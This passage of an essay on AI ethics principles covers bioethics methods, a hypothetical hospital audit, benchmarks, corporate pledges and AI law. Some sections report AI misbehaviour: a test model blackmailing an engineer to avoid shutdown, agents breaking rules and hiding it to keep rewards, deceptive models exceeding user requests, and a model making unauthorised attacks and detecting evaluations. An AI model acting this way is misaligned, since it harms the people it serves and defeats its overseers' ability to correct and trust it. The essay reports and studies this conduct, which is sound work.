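Nyrup recommends a procedure called accountability for reasonableness, which Norman Daniels and James Sabin designed for rationing health care. Decision-makers must publish their reasons, and use only reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. They must let people challenge decisions, and revise them in light of new evidence or arguments. Someone must also enforce these conditions. People who disagree with a decision may still accept it as legitimate, as they might accept an acquittal after a fair trial even if they believe the defendant is guilty.

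Nyrup keeps the four principles as a way of naming the values at stake. His proposed procedure avoids two of Mittelstadt's difficulties because it does not require developers to belong to one profession or to share an aim with everyone their systems affect. A lender could use it to decide how to weigh privacy against accuracy, even though its customers want different things. But accountability is still needed, because a lender that adopts the procedure voluntarily can drop it as soon as a decision becomes expensive.

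## Turning principles into decisions

A lender that publishes its reasons and hears its customers' objections still has to decide how much of their privacy to give up for a more accurate credit score. Beauchamp and Childress would have the lender specify the principles at stake, then balance those that still conflict. Their critics doubt that the principles help much with either step.

### The checklist charge

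Clouser and Gert made the best-known version of this criticism in *A Critique of Principlism* (1990). By Beauchamp's account, they hold that the four principles are little more than a checklist of headings for values and cannot guide practice as moral rules do. The rule "Do not deceive your patients" forbids a specific act, whereas "justice" is only a reminder to think about fairness. In *Common Morality as an Alternative to Principlism*, Clouser (1995) adds that the principles of Kant, Mill and Rawls each come from a unified moral theory. He argues that because Beauchamp and Childress's principles do not, people have trouble reconciling them or even reading them as instructions.

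Clouser and Gert object that the four principles only list topics. A checklist can save lives, as the one for inserting catheters did, but that one gave doctors steps to follow.

Balancing alone is a weak way to resolve conflicts between principles. The early editions of *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* relied on it, as Furlan (2024) notes in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, and Richardson objected that intuitive balancing is arbitrary. If two doctors have different intuitions about how much weight privacy deserves, neither can show that the other is wrong. Richardson proposed specification in 1990, and Beauchamp and Childress adopted it in later editions.

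He set three conditions for it. Anyone who obeys the narrower norm must thereby obey the original one. The narrower norm must add more than an exception, such as who must act, when and by what means. This added content must be relevant to the original norm.

Beauchamp gives the example of a doctor who also does research. As a researcher, she should produce knowledge that will help future patients, but as a doctor, she should do what is best for her current patients. One specification forbids doctors from using their own patients as research subjects. Another allows it if the doctor tells them about her two roles and any conflict of interest. Either specification gives her an instruction she can follow, which the principle of beneficence alone did not.

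### A hospital that wants to know its patients' ethnicity

In this invented case, a hospital uses software to find signs of lung disease on chest X-rays. The managers have read that similar software works less well for Black patients, and want to check whether theirs misses more disease in some ethnic groups. The hospital has never recorded ethnicity, so they plan to add a compulsory question to the admission form. A group of patients objects. Some fear a data leak, and others fear that immigration officials will ask for the records.

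The managers begin by identifying the conflict. Justice supports the check, because some groups may be getting worse diagnoses. Beneficence also supports it, because a fault has to be found before it can be fixed. Respect for autonomy supports the patients who want to keep the information private. Non-maleficence supports both sides, because a missed tumour harms a patient and a leak of the information may too.

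Applying each principle to everyone affected also helps. Ainslie's *Principlism* does this with the case of a man with HIV who has unprotected sex with partners who do not know he is infected. Respect for autonomy protects the man's confidentiality, but it also supports telling his partners, who cannot make their own decision without the facts. Similarly, a woman at the hospital deciding whether to accept the software's all-clear or ask for a second opinion would want to know how well it works for people like her, and she can find out only if enough other patients give their ethnicity.

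Next, the managers specify each principle.

| Principle | Specified for this hospital |
|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | Ask for ethnicity separately from admission, explain what it is for and who will see it, and treat patients who decline the same as everyone else |
| Justice | Compare how often the software misses disease in each ethnic group, and stop relying on it if one group does markedly worse |
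| Non-maleficence | Keep the answers apart from medical records, show them only to the auditors, and delete them after the check |
| Beneficence | Ask only if the hospital has the money and authority to act on the result |

The norm for autonomy meets Richardson's conditions because staff who follow it are respecting patients' choices and know how to do so. The norm "Respect patients' privacy unless the hospital needs the data" would not meet them, because it only adds an exception and staff could obey it while ignoring every objection.

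These norms remove much of the conflict. The question is no longer compulsory, so patients who mind it can decline. But the plan works only if enough people answer. Suppose the software misses 10% of cases among most patients and 20% in one minority group, and that 200 members of that group have the disease. If all 200 gave their ethnicity, the auditors would expect to find about 40 missed cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the group's miss rate would run from about 15% to 26%. If only 20 did, they would expect four missed cases and an interval from about 6% to 44%. That interval includes 10%, so they could not tell whether the software missed more cases in this group than among other patients. The patients who answered might also differ from the rest, for instance if people who distrust the hospital are less likely to answer and also come in later and sicker.

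If too few patients give their ethnicity, the managers have to balance checking the software for each ethnic group against respecting patients' refusals. They could get the missing data without permission, by matching patients to another agency's records or guessing ethnicity from surnames, but this would override the people who refused. Before considering this, they should look for alternatives. The manufacturer may have test results for each ethnic group, or the hospital could run the software on a research collection of X-rays from volunteers who gave their ethnicity. Either check would be less exact but would not override anyone's refusal.

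If neither exists, the answer depends largely on whether the law lets immigration officials obtain hospital data. If it doesn't, an ethics committee could reasonably approve matching records without consent, provided the auditors never see names. If it does, the hospital cannot keep its promise of confidentiality, and the refusals should stand. Radiologists would then have to read every scan without relying on the software, because the hospital would not know which patients belonged to the group at risk.

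### Where judgement enters

The managers had to use judgement even before they began balancing. They chose to ask patients for permission, but they could have recorded everyone's ethnicity from existing documents and let people opt out. That norm arguably meets Richardson's conditions too, and it would produce far more data. By choosing to ask permission, the managers had already given privacy some priority over the check. Furlan makes this objection to specification in general. Specification seems to depend on an earlier decision about which principle should yield, and its supporters have not fully explained how to compare rival specifications.

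More detail would not remove the need for judgement. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that the wording of rules is always somewhat open, so people must interpret it. "Markedly worse" is an example. The managers could replace it with "five percentage points worse", but someone would still have to decide whether a gap of four points was acceptable for a fatal disease. Furlan thinks that no finite set of rules can capture morality, because a case can always arise in which following the rules seems wrong.

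So Clouser and Gert are right that the principles did not produce the decision by themselves. It also depended heavily on facts about the law and the number of patients who answered. But the principles did help the managers notice that refusing to collect the data could also hurt people. According to the philosopher John McMillan, whose criticism appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*, newcomers tend to assign an issue to one of the four principles and then give autonomy priority. Here that would mean dropping the plan as soon as anyone objected, and perhaps leaving a minority group with worse diagnoses.

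According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beauchamp and Childress have answered most critics by incorporating their ideas, but Gert remained a critic. The system he built with Clouser and Charles Culver puts not harming people above its other principles. This ranking would be little help to the hospital, which risks harming someone whether or not it collects the data.

### Reasoning from precedents

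Casuistry decides a new case by comparing it with cases whose answers people already accept. Its modern defenders, Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, drew on their experience with the commission behind the Belmont Report. Ainslie shows how they might approach the case of the man with HIV. In the Tarasoff case, a California court held that psychiatrists have a duty to protect the potential victims of violent patients. If infecting an unsuspecting partner is similar enough to violence, the man's doctors have a duty to warn her.

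For the X-ray software, a casuist might begin with the algorithm that predicted medical costs. Obermeyer and colleagues used a hospital's records of race to show that the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs, and few people think they were wrong to look. The New York taxi data are a precedent against collecting such data, because poorly disguised records exposed drivers' incomes and possibly their religion. The hospital's plan has a similar purpose to the first case and avoids the worst feature of the second, since the hospital would publish nothing. In a third precedent, gay activists in the 1980s resisted the reporting of HIV infections by name. They had good reason to fear discrimination, as the hospital's patients may have now. The casuist would probably let the hospital collect the data, but without names and after consulting the groups most at risk.

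That is close to the answer from the four principles. Doctors may find it easier to reach, because they already compare each patient with earlier ones. Comparing cases also suits people who disagree about moral theory, as the Belmont commissioners did.

The casuist's conclusion depends heavily on which precedent they start from. During the Second World War, the US Census Bureau helped the authorities locate Japanese Americans for internment. Someone starting from that precedent might conclude that no public body should hold lists of people by ethnicity. To decide which precedent is closer, the managers need to know which similarities matter, and Beauchamp argues that this requires a principle. The facts of a case alone do not show that a shared purpose matters more than a shared risk. He adds that classical casuistry declined after 1650, when it became clear that its methods could justify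 opposite conclusions.

Some casuists accept this and use principles alongside cases. More radical casuists hold that principles only summarise our reactions to cases. Their approach is less suited to AI, which raises many questions with no settled precedent.

### Judging by character

Virtue ethics is concerned with what a person of good character would do. An honest manager would tell patients that the software might be worse for some of them, even though this is embarrassing. A compassionate receptionist would notice that a refugee is frightened by the question and explain it again or drop it. The specified norms require an explanation, but a receptionist could satisfy them by reading a script aloud without looking at the patient.

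Motives matter too. One hospital may run the check because it cares about its patients, and another because its lawyers want evidence for a future lawsuit. Both would collect the same data, but the second has a reason to hide a bad result. Beauchamp describes a doctor who meets all her obligations but detests her patients and wants only to make money and avoid being sued. He agrees with virtue theorists that her character is deeply defective, and that principles of right action do not capture what is wrong with her.

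But virtue does not settle the policy, because one honest and compassionate manager could favour asking permission while another favoured letting people opt out. Patients also have to rely on auditors they will never meet and whose character they cannot judge. Beauchamp thinks that rights and procedures usually matter more than character in dealings between strangers, and patients can check a written rule about who may see the data. The hospital needs both the rule and staff who care about its purpose.

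### A board for military AI

AI ethicists have developed their own methods for turning principles into decisions. In *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024) propose one for defence that gives this task to an independent board, whose members include experts, technology providers and representatives of civil society. They warn that institutions otherwise tend to leave hard moral choices to employees who lack the expertise to make them. In *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) find this problem in American military guidance. For example, one set of questions for developers includes whether they have identified the stakeholders, but gives no criteria for who counts as one.

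The board first divides a system's life into stages, such as procurement, design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement, and notes who is accountable at each stage and what could go wrong. It then interprets each principle by its purpose, as a judge might read a constitution, and turns the principle into requirements that a project must meet before moving to the next stage. Taddeo and colleagues illustrate this with a principle from Britain's Ministry of Defence, that AI must respect the people it affects. They suggest that before design begins, the buyer should have an analysis of the ethical risks, evidence that the benefits justify any breach of people's rights, and proof that the supplier shares information when asked.

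When principles conflict, the board states when each one takes priority. In the hospital's case, it might decide that privacy takes priority if the manufacturer can supply test results by ethnic group, and that the check takes priority if the manufacturer can't and the law protects the data. This is better than deciding each case separately, because staff can apply the same rule to the next piece of software and patients can criticise the rule in advance.

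The method gives more guidance on who should decide and when than on what they should decide. Under the requirement for "evidence that the benefits justify any breach", the board must still weigh the benefits against the breach, as before. The example is also hypothetical, since no such board wrote the requirements. Independence may be hard to achieve in defence, where the ministry controls access to most of the facts. The article discloses that the ministry sponsored this research and that Taddeo sits on its ethics advisory board.

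### Testing models on the four principles

Doctors increasingly consult language models, so it matters whether the models can also reason with the principles. *PRINCIPLISMQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 3,648 questions about medical ethics. The 2,182 multiple-choice questions, drawn from textbooks, test whether a model knows the principles. The other 1,466 are open-ended and based on case articles in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*. In one, a doctor can either discharge or restrain a patient, and both options are medically acceptable.

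For each open-ended question, Hong and colleagues listed the considerations that a good answer should include, usually four or five, based on the experts' commentary published with the case. Another language model gives an answer one point for each consideration it fully covers, half a point for each it partly covers and nothing for each it omits. An answer that fully covers two of four considerations and partly covers a third scores 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%. To check the model's scoring, three medical experts graded 480 of the answers. The model's scores agreed with the experts' average slightly better than the experts agreed with one another.

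| Model | Knowledge | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 74.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.7% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 55.6% |
| Gemma3-27B | 65.5% | 40.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | 64.4% | 64.3% |

Twenty of the 24 models scored lower on practice than on knowledge, and Hong and colleagues conclude that the models have ethical knowledge but difficulty applying it. The two scores are not directly comparable, because guessing can raise a score on the multiple-choice knowledge test but not on the open practice questions. Differences between models are better evidence that a model's knowledge of the principles is a poor guide to how well it will apply them. Gemma3-27B was only nine points behind o3 on knowledge but 41 points behind on practice. MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma with extra medical training, scored 24 points higher than Gemma3-27B on practice and about one point lower on knowledge.

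Hong and colleagues say that they removed questions that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly, so it is puzzling that both models went on to answer at least 70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. They also report that models struggle most with beneficence, especially in practice, but their figures show this weakness mainly in the multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 scored 51% on beneficence and 80% on autonomy in those questions, but about 71% on both in the open-ended ones.

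Companies have since released far more capable models, so the scores are out of date. A more lasting limitation of the scoring method is that models earn marks for mentioning considerations, even if they weigh them badly, so Clouser and Gert's complaint about checklists applies here too. On the ethnicity case, a model could name privacy, fairness, consent and the risk of a leak, then recommend the compulsory question and still get full marks.

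### Principles written for models

Developers can also write principles for the models themselves. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude. It has more than 20,000 words (Rozenshtein, 2026, *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*). It ranks those who may instruct the model, with Anthropic first, then businesses that build on Claude, then individual users. Anthropic uses the document in supervised learning, where a model learns to imitate examples, and in reinforcement learning, where the model gets rewards for good responses (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026, *Scaling Laws*).

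An earlier constitution for Claude focused on explicit principles, while the new one relies more on judging the situation, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). Bioethics moved in a similar direction when Beauchamp and Childress gave up the top-down reasoning of their first edition and allowed principles to be revised in light of judgements about cases.

A developer could instead put a model's principles in a fixed order. If human control ranked above finishing a task, for example, the model would have to leave a task unfinished when it could finish only by getting around the rules.

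Beauchamp and Childress doubt that any fixed ranking of their principles would last. A ranking makes more sense for a model than for a doctor. A doctor has had years of supervised practice, and a medical board can stop her from working if her judgement proves bad. Developers have no comparable grounds for trusting a model to decide when it may override the people in charge. The ranking could delay urgent treatment, since a model that orders drugs might stop over a missing signature while a patient waits. But if the model reports that it has stopped, a nurse can step in. She may not get that chance if the model works around the rule without telling anyone.

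Principles for chatbots are especially hard to specify by listing what a model may say because, as Xu and colleagues point out, the same sympathetic sentence may console one user and strengthen another's delusion. They therefore specify principles by type of situation. If a user keeps asking a chatbot to confirm a suspicion, for example, the danger is that it will tell her what she wants to hear. If she is injured, a long, sympathetic reply could delay her in getting help.

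### Training on reasons and training on examples

A written principle affects a model only if training on it works. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training on older versions of Claude by measuring how often the models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour, averaged over three tests |
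|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples that also give ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of the examples with reasons | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last result is the most interesting because, in the training examples, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. This training used about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), while the larger set of similar dilemmas used 85 million. It also improved the model's results on a separate, broader assessment. Training on cases like the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. A developer who relied on that kind of training could make the problem harder to detect without fixing it.

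To write the advice, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude draft an answer to each dilemma, then rewrite it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI. This cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than showing examples alone, and that combining the two works best.

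This is some of the best evidence that written principles can change how a model behaves, but it comes from only a few kinds of test on older models. The "reasons" are explanations the model writes for users, and they may not reflect how it reaches its decisions. Good results on one test can also mislead. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in that test. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike its training. A hospital should therefore test a model on its own cases, whatever principles the developer's constitution contains.

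### Noticing that there is a problem

The bioethicist Larry Churchill (2026), in *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?*, doubts that better reasoning would be enough. A model could reason very well about moral problems and still fail to recognise one. In his experience, ethics also takes emotion, imagination, memory and good habits, which together form an "ethical sensibility". He writes that "unlike music and mathematics, ethics has no prodigies", and that people develop this sensibility slowly, with mentors who correct them and a community that supports them.

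He also discusses AI agents that broke rules and then hid it, apparently to avoid losing a reward. He sees avoiding such a loss as the most elementary kind of moral motivation, which most people outgrow. Churchill does not rule out moral growth in machines, but asks why it would bring out only the best human capacities and not greed or destructiveness as well.

The advice experiment partly addresses his point, since what the model learned in one setting carried over to a very different one. But it does not show that models notice moral problems, because its test scenarios, like the questions from Hong and colleagues, present an obvious dilemma.

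Principles are harder to apply in everyday work. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) observe in *(No) Separation of Concerns* that AI coding agents make many ethical choices that look like technical details. An agent that adds a feature may decide how long to keep people's data, or whether to copy personal details into an error log. If a developer approves the work without noticing these choices, nobody may have made them deliberately.

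An agent could easily undermine the hospital's plan this way. The managers promised to delete patients' answers and to show them only to the auditors. If an agent builds the database and copies every entry into a routine backup, it breaks both promises before anyone has considered privacy. Cheong and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which choices an agent must refer to a person, and pairing written instructions with automatic checks. For example, an engineer could add a test that fails whenever ethnicity appears in a backup. The test would work whether or not the agent recognized a moral problem, but only if someone at the hospital had thought to add it.

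## Whether published principles change conduct

An engineer who has read the hospital's promises about patients' data may still leave their ethnicity in the backups. In 2019, Hagendorff asked whether AI ethics guidelines affect people's decisions and answered, "No, most often not". He argued mainly from theory, because hardly anyone had studied what organisations did after publishing their principles. Direct evidence is still scarce, and some of the best concerns an older code of ethics for programmers.

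### An experiment with the ACM code

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 dilemmas, seven of them based on questions from a programmers' forum, and chose one of two actions or "unsure". One dilemma was whether to copy work data to a personal drive to continue at home or stay late at the office.

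The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any dilemma. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars emit less pollution when it detected an inspection. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

With groups of 49 and 56, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. With answers split about evenly, a test of one dilemma would miss a true difference of 15 percentage points about two times in three. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the result suggests that the text of the code added little to a general appeal to ethics. It does not show whether the appeal itself had any effect. Participants also only said what they would do, with no job or deadline at stake, and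 in real life they would have had more than two options.

McNamara and colleagues modelled their experiment on a 1998 study of business students, which also found no significant effect. But they also cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code of ethics.

Recognising the Volkswagen case from the news seemed to affect students' decisions more than the code of ethics did. None of the 19 students who recognised it would write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may already be more careful, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison would be. Still, casuists would not be surprised if programmers learned more from one notorious case than from a page of principles.

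### Codes that someone enforces

Enforcement is the most likely missing factor. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) combined more than thirty years of research on unethical decisions at work. It found that merely having a code made no detectable difference after accounting for other influences, but people made fewer unethical choices where the organisation enforced its code. Several influences also predicted people's behaviour better than they predicted people's stated intentions, so questionnaires like McNamara and colleagues' may understate what affects conduct.

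*Good apples in good barrels*, a later study, cautions that the finding about enforcement rests on few studies. It also reports that conscientious people respond more to enforcement, though they presumably need it least. A company that punishes breaches probably has managers who care about ethics in other ways, so a correlation can't show how much the punishment itself contributes.

Even with these doubts, the finding supports Mittelstadt's emphasis on accountability. Few of the early measures for putting AI principles into practice had legal force. Of the 121 that Tidjon and Khomh collected in 2022, 20 were laws or regulations, 28 were software tools and 26 were further guidelines.

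### Ethics washing as a claim to test

A company may sincerely hold the principles it publishes even if nobody can make it follow them. Critics often use "ethics washing" as an insult, but it is also a claim about what a company would have done without its principles. Nobody can observe that directly, though outsiders can ask which events would be more likely if the company were sincere.

| What to check | If the company is sincere | If the principles are for show |
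|---|---|---|
| What the principles exclude | Some work the company could profit from | Nothing that anyone was planning |
| Who can stop a project | Someone with no stake in its launch | Only the managers who want to launch it |
| What happens when a promise becomes expensive | The company sometimes pays the price | The promise gives way |
| How the company changes a promise | It says what it is dropping and why | It drops the promise without mentioning it |

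An annual report on responsible AI is weak evidence that a company is sincere about its principles, because an insincere company would publish one too. Cancelling a product is stronger evidence, because an insincere company would seldom do it. A broken promise is not clear evidence of insincerity, since people also break promises they meant when they made them.

### Google's promise about weapons

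In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April, and dozens resigned in May (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google published its AI principles in June, days after confirming that it would not renew the contract (CBS News, *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*).

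Google described the principles as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Unusually for a company, it also listed applications it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything whose purpose goes against international law and human rights. Google added that it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue.

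The principles excluded work that Google could have profited from. In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some of the required government certifications. The withdrawal is better evidence that the principles changed Google's conduct than its decision to drop Project Maven, which staff protests had brought about before the principles were published.

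The evidence from later years is less favourable. In 2021, while the pledges were still in force, Google took on Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Google supplies AI tools under the contract to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers. Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence, but outsiders have had little means of checking this.

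In February 2025, a few weeks after its chief executive attended Donald Trump's inauguration, Google removed the list of excluded applications (Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). *Responsible AI*, Google's post announcing the new principles, cites global competition and argues that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that "supports national security". Google still promises to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. But the post doesn't mention the pledges Google dropped, and Senator Markey's office objected to this omission in a letter to the company.

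A classified contract with the Pentagon followed in April 2026. On 1 May the US Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements on using AI on classified networks (EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026)). Biddle reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, resigned over the contract in October. Alex Turner, a researcher who had opposed the deal internally, also left. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* reports that the laboratory's head, Demis Hassabis, insisted that the principles "haven't changed", although Hassabis had co-written the post announcing the update. He may have meant the commitment to weigh benefits against risks, which is in both versions. Google (2026) also says its work "continues to be guided by our AI Principles", but it could have said this after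 almost any revision.

"Ethics washing" fits the revision better than it fits the original pledge. If the list had never affected anything, Google could have left it on its website and ignored it, so removing it suggests that someone expected it to constrain or at least embarrass the company. It is more plausible that the promise had some force while employees were protesting and Google could afford to forgo the contracts, and that Google withdrew it when competition made it more expensive to keep than that it was empty from the start. That is little comfort to anyone who relied on the promise, because Google could release itself by rewriting a web page, as a doctor can't do with her duty to a patient.

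### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI put safety ahead of a product launch in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The announcement came a day before the company's annual developer event, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic.

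Other actions also suggest that OpenAI took its commitments seriously. It had earlier paused some training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and held back certain larger training runs for longer (OpenAI). It also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use (OpenAI). Because this evaluation can stop a project, it is much closer to an enforced code than to a list of values.

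In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) doubts the cynical explanation that OpenAI was advertising its product's power by calling it too dangerous to sell, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. He gives OpenAI credit for scrapping the model but thinks the decision should not have been OpenAI's to make. Competitors have strong incentives to release their own models during a delay, and OpenAI's record is mixed. When its agents gained access to Australian government medical data, the company apparently took weeks to tell officials.

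OpenAI's standards are also hard to check from outside. On the day of the cancellation, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The model often showed signs of detecting the simulation, though it also attacked targets it had described as real. Outsiders can't tell from this how much worse the cancelled model was or exactly what standard OpenAI had set.

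A company's requirements can also change. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, because one company's restraint achieves less if another sells the same thing. But the clause weakens OpenAI's promise most when competition is strong, and Google gave up its own promise in those same conditions.

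The case therefore suggests that companies' commitments are not always for show. But by September 2026 OpenAI also had legal duties, so the case is not good evidence of what voluntary commitments achieve by themselves.

### How human oversight became Article 14

The European Union provides the clearest example of principles becoming law. In its 2019 guidelines, the European Commission's expert group derived a requirement for human oversight from respect for human autonomy. It described several forms of oversight, ranging from approving every decision to supervising the system as a whole. It advised stricter testing and governance where people could exercise less oversight.

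In a February 2020 white paper, the Commission found that many existing laws already reflected some of the group's seven requirements, but that in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its preamble names the 2019 guidelines and lists their seven requirements, so we know the drafters drew on them. Human oversight of high-risk systems became Article 14, with related duties in Article 26.

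| | Expert group, 2019 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems | All AI systems | High-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring |
| Who must act | Anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI | The provider designs the system for oversight; the organisation using it appoints competent, trained overseers with authority |
| What overseers need | Enough control for the system and its risks | The means to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it |
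| Penalty | None | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company |

This is specification in Richardson's sense, and the law is stricter for some uses. If software identifies someone from a distance by their face, two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

The law still can't guarantee that oversight works. But if a bank gave its loan officers too little time to overrule the software, a regulator could argue that this breached the duty to make oversight effective, which no one could do under the guidelines.

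Banks do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it, largely because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The requirement will now become enforceable on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring, more than eight years after the guidelines. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys, it will apply from 2 August 2028.

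### What California and New York enforce

The American state laws build on the safety frameworks in which AI companies describe how they test for catastrophic risks, and draw little on lists of ethical principles. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish such a framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish a framework and gives them 72 hours to report incidents.

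Under SB 53, a company still writes its own framework, but California can fine the company for not following it. A company that makes a material change must publish the revised framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Google's silence about its dropped pledges would not meet that standard, but the law would not have covered those pledges. It covers risks such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people, and it leaves out discrimination, privacy and most military contracts. The EU's AI Act would not have held Google to its promise about weapons either, because it excludes systems used only for military purposes.

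California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation. The laws' main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of any such company's annual revenue. Bad publicity and the threat of further regulation probably matter more to these companies than the fine.

Companies have begun to separate their legal duties from their voluntary commitments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties, including those under the EU's AI Act, while the company's older Preparedness Framework still covers practices that may go further. The two may define catastrophic risk differently, so anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to a commitment has to check which document contains it.

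### Did principles delay the law or prepare it?

Hagendorff shares Mittelstadt's worry that the industry's guidelines discourage legislation, and adds that companies can point to their membership of the Partnership on AI to stifle calls for regulation. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the EU expert group, made a similar complaint in April 2019, when he called the group's own guidelines ethics washing. He wrote that he had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens, and that the final text had dropped the term after pressure from industry.

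The timing of the EU's law does not fit this account very well. In July 2019, three months after the guidelines were published, Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose AI legislation within her first hundred days as president of the Commission. She missed that deadline by more than a year, but if the guidelines were meant to persuade the Commission that no law was needed, they failed almost at once. The Commission used them as a checklist for finding gaps in existing law.

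The AI Act also went beyond the guidelines in places. Since February 2025 it has banned many forms of social scoring, one of the practices Metzinger wanted to rule out, but it does not regulate autonomous weapons.

The argument that principles delay regulation is stronger for the United States, where companies published principles from 2018 onwards and Congress passed no general law on AI. But Congress has not passed a general privacy law either, despite decades of debate, so it might not have passed an AI law even if companies had published no principles.

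Whether principles change conduct depends a lot on who commissions them. The EU's expert group advised the body that proposes European laws, and that body could turn the group's requirements into articles. Google's principles were promises about its own conduct, so anyone who had accepted them as a substitute for law had nothing to enforce when Google withdrew them. Even in Europe, legislation did not end the delays. After the Act had passed, lawmakers postponed the duty of human oversight for credit scoring by another sixteen months, for reasons unrelated to ethics guidelines.
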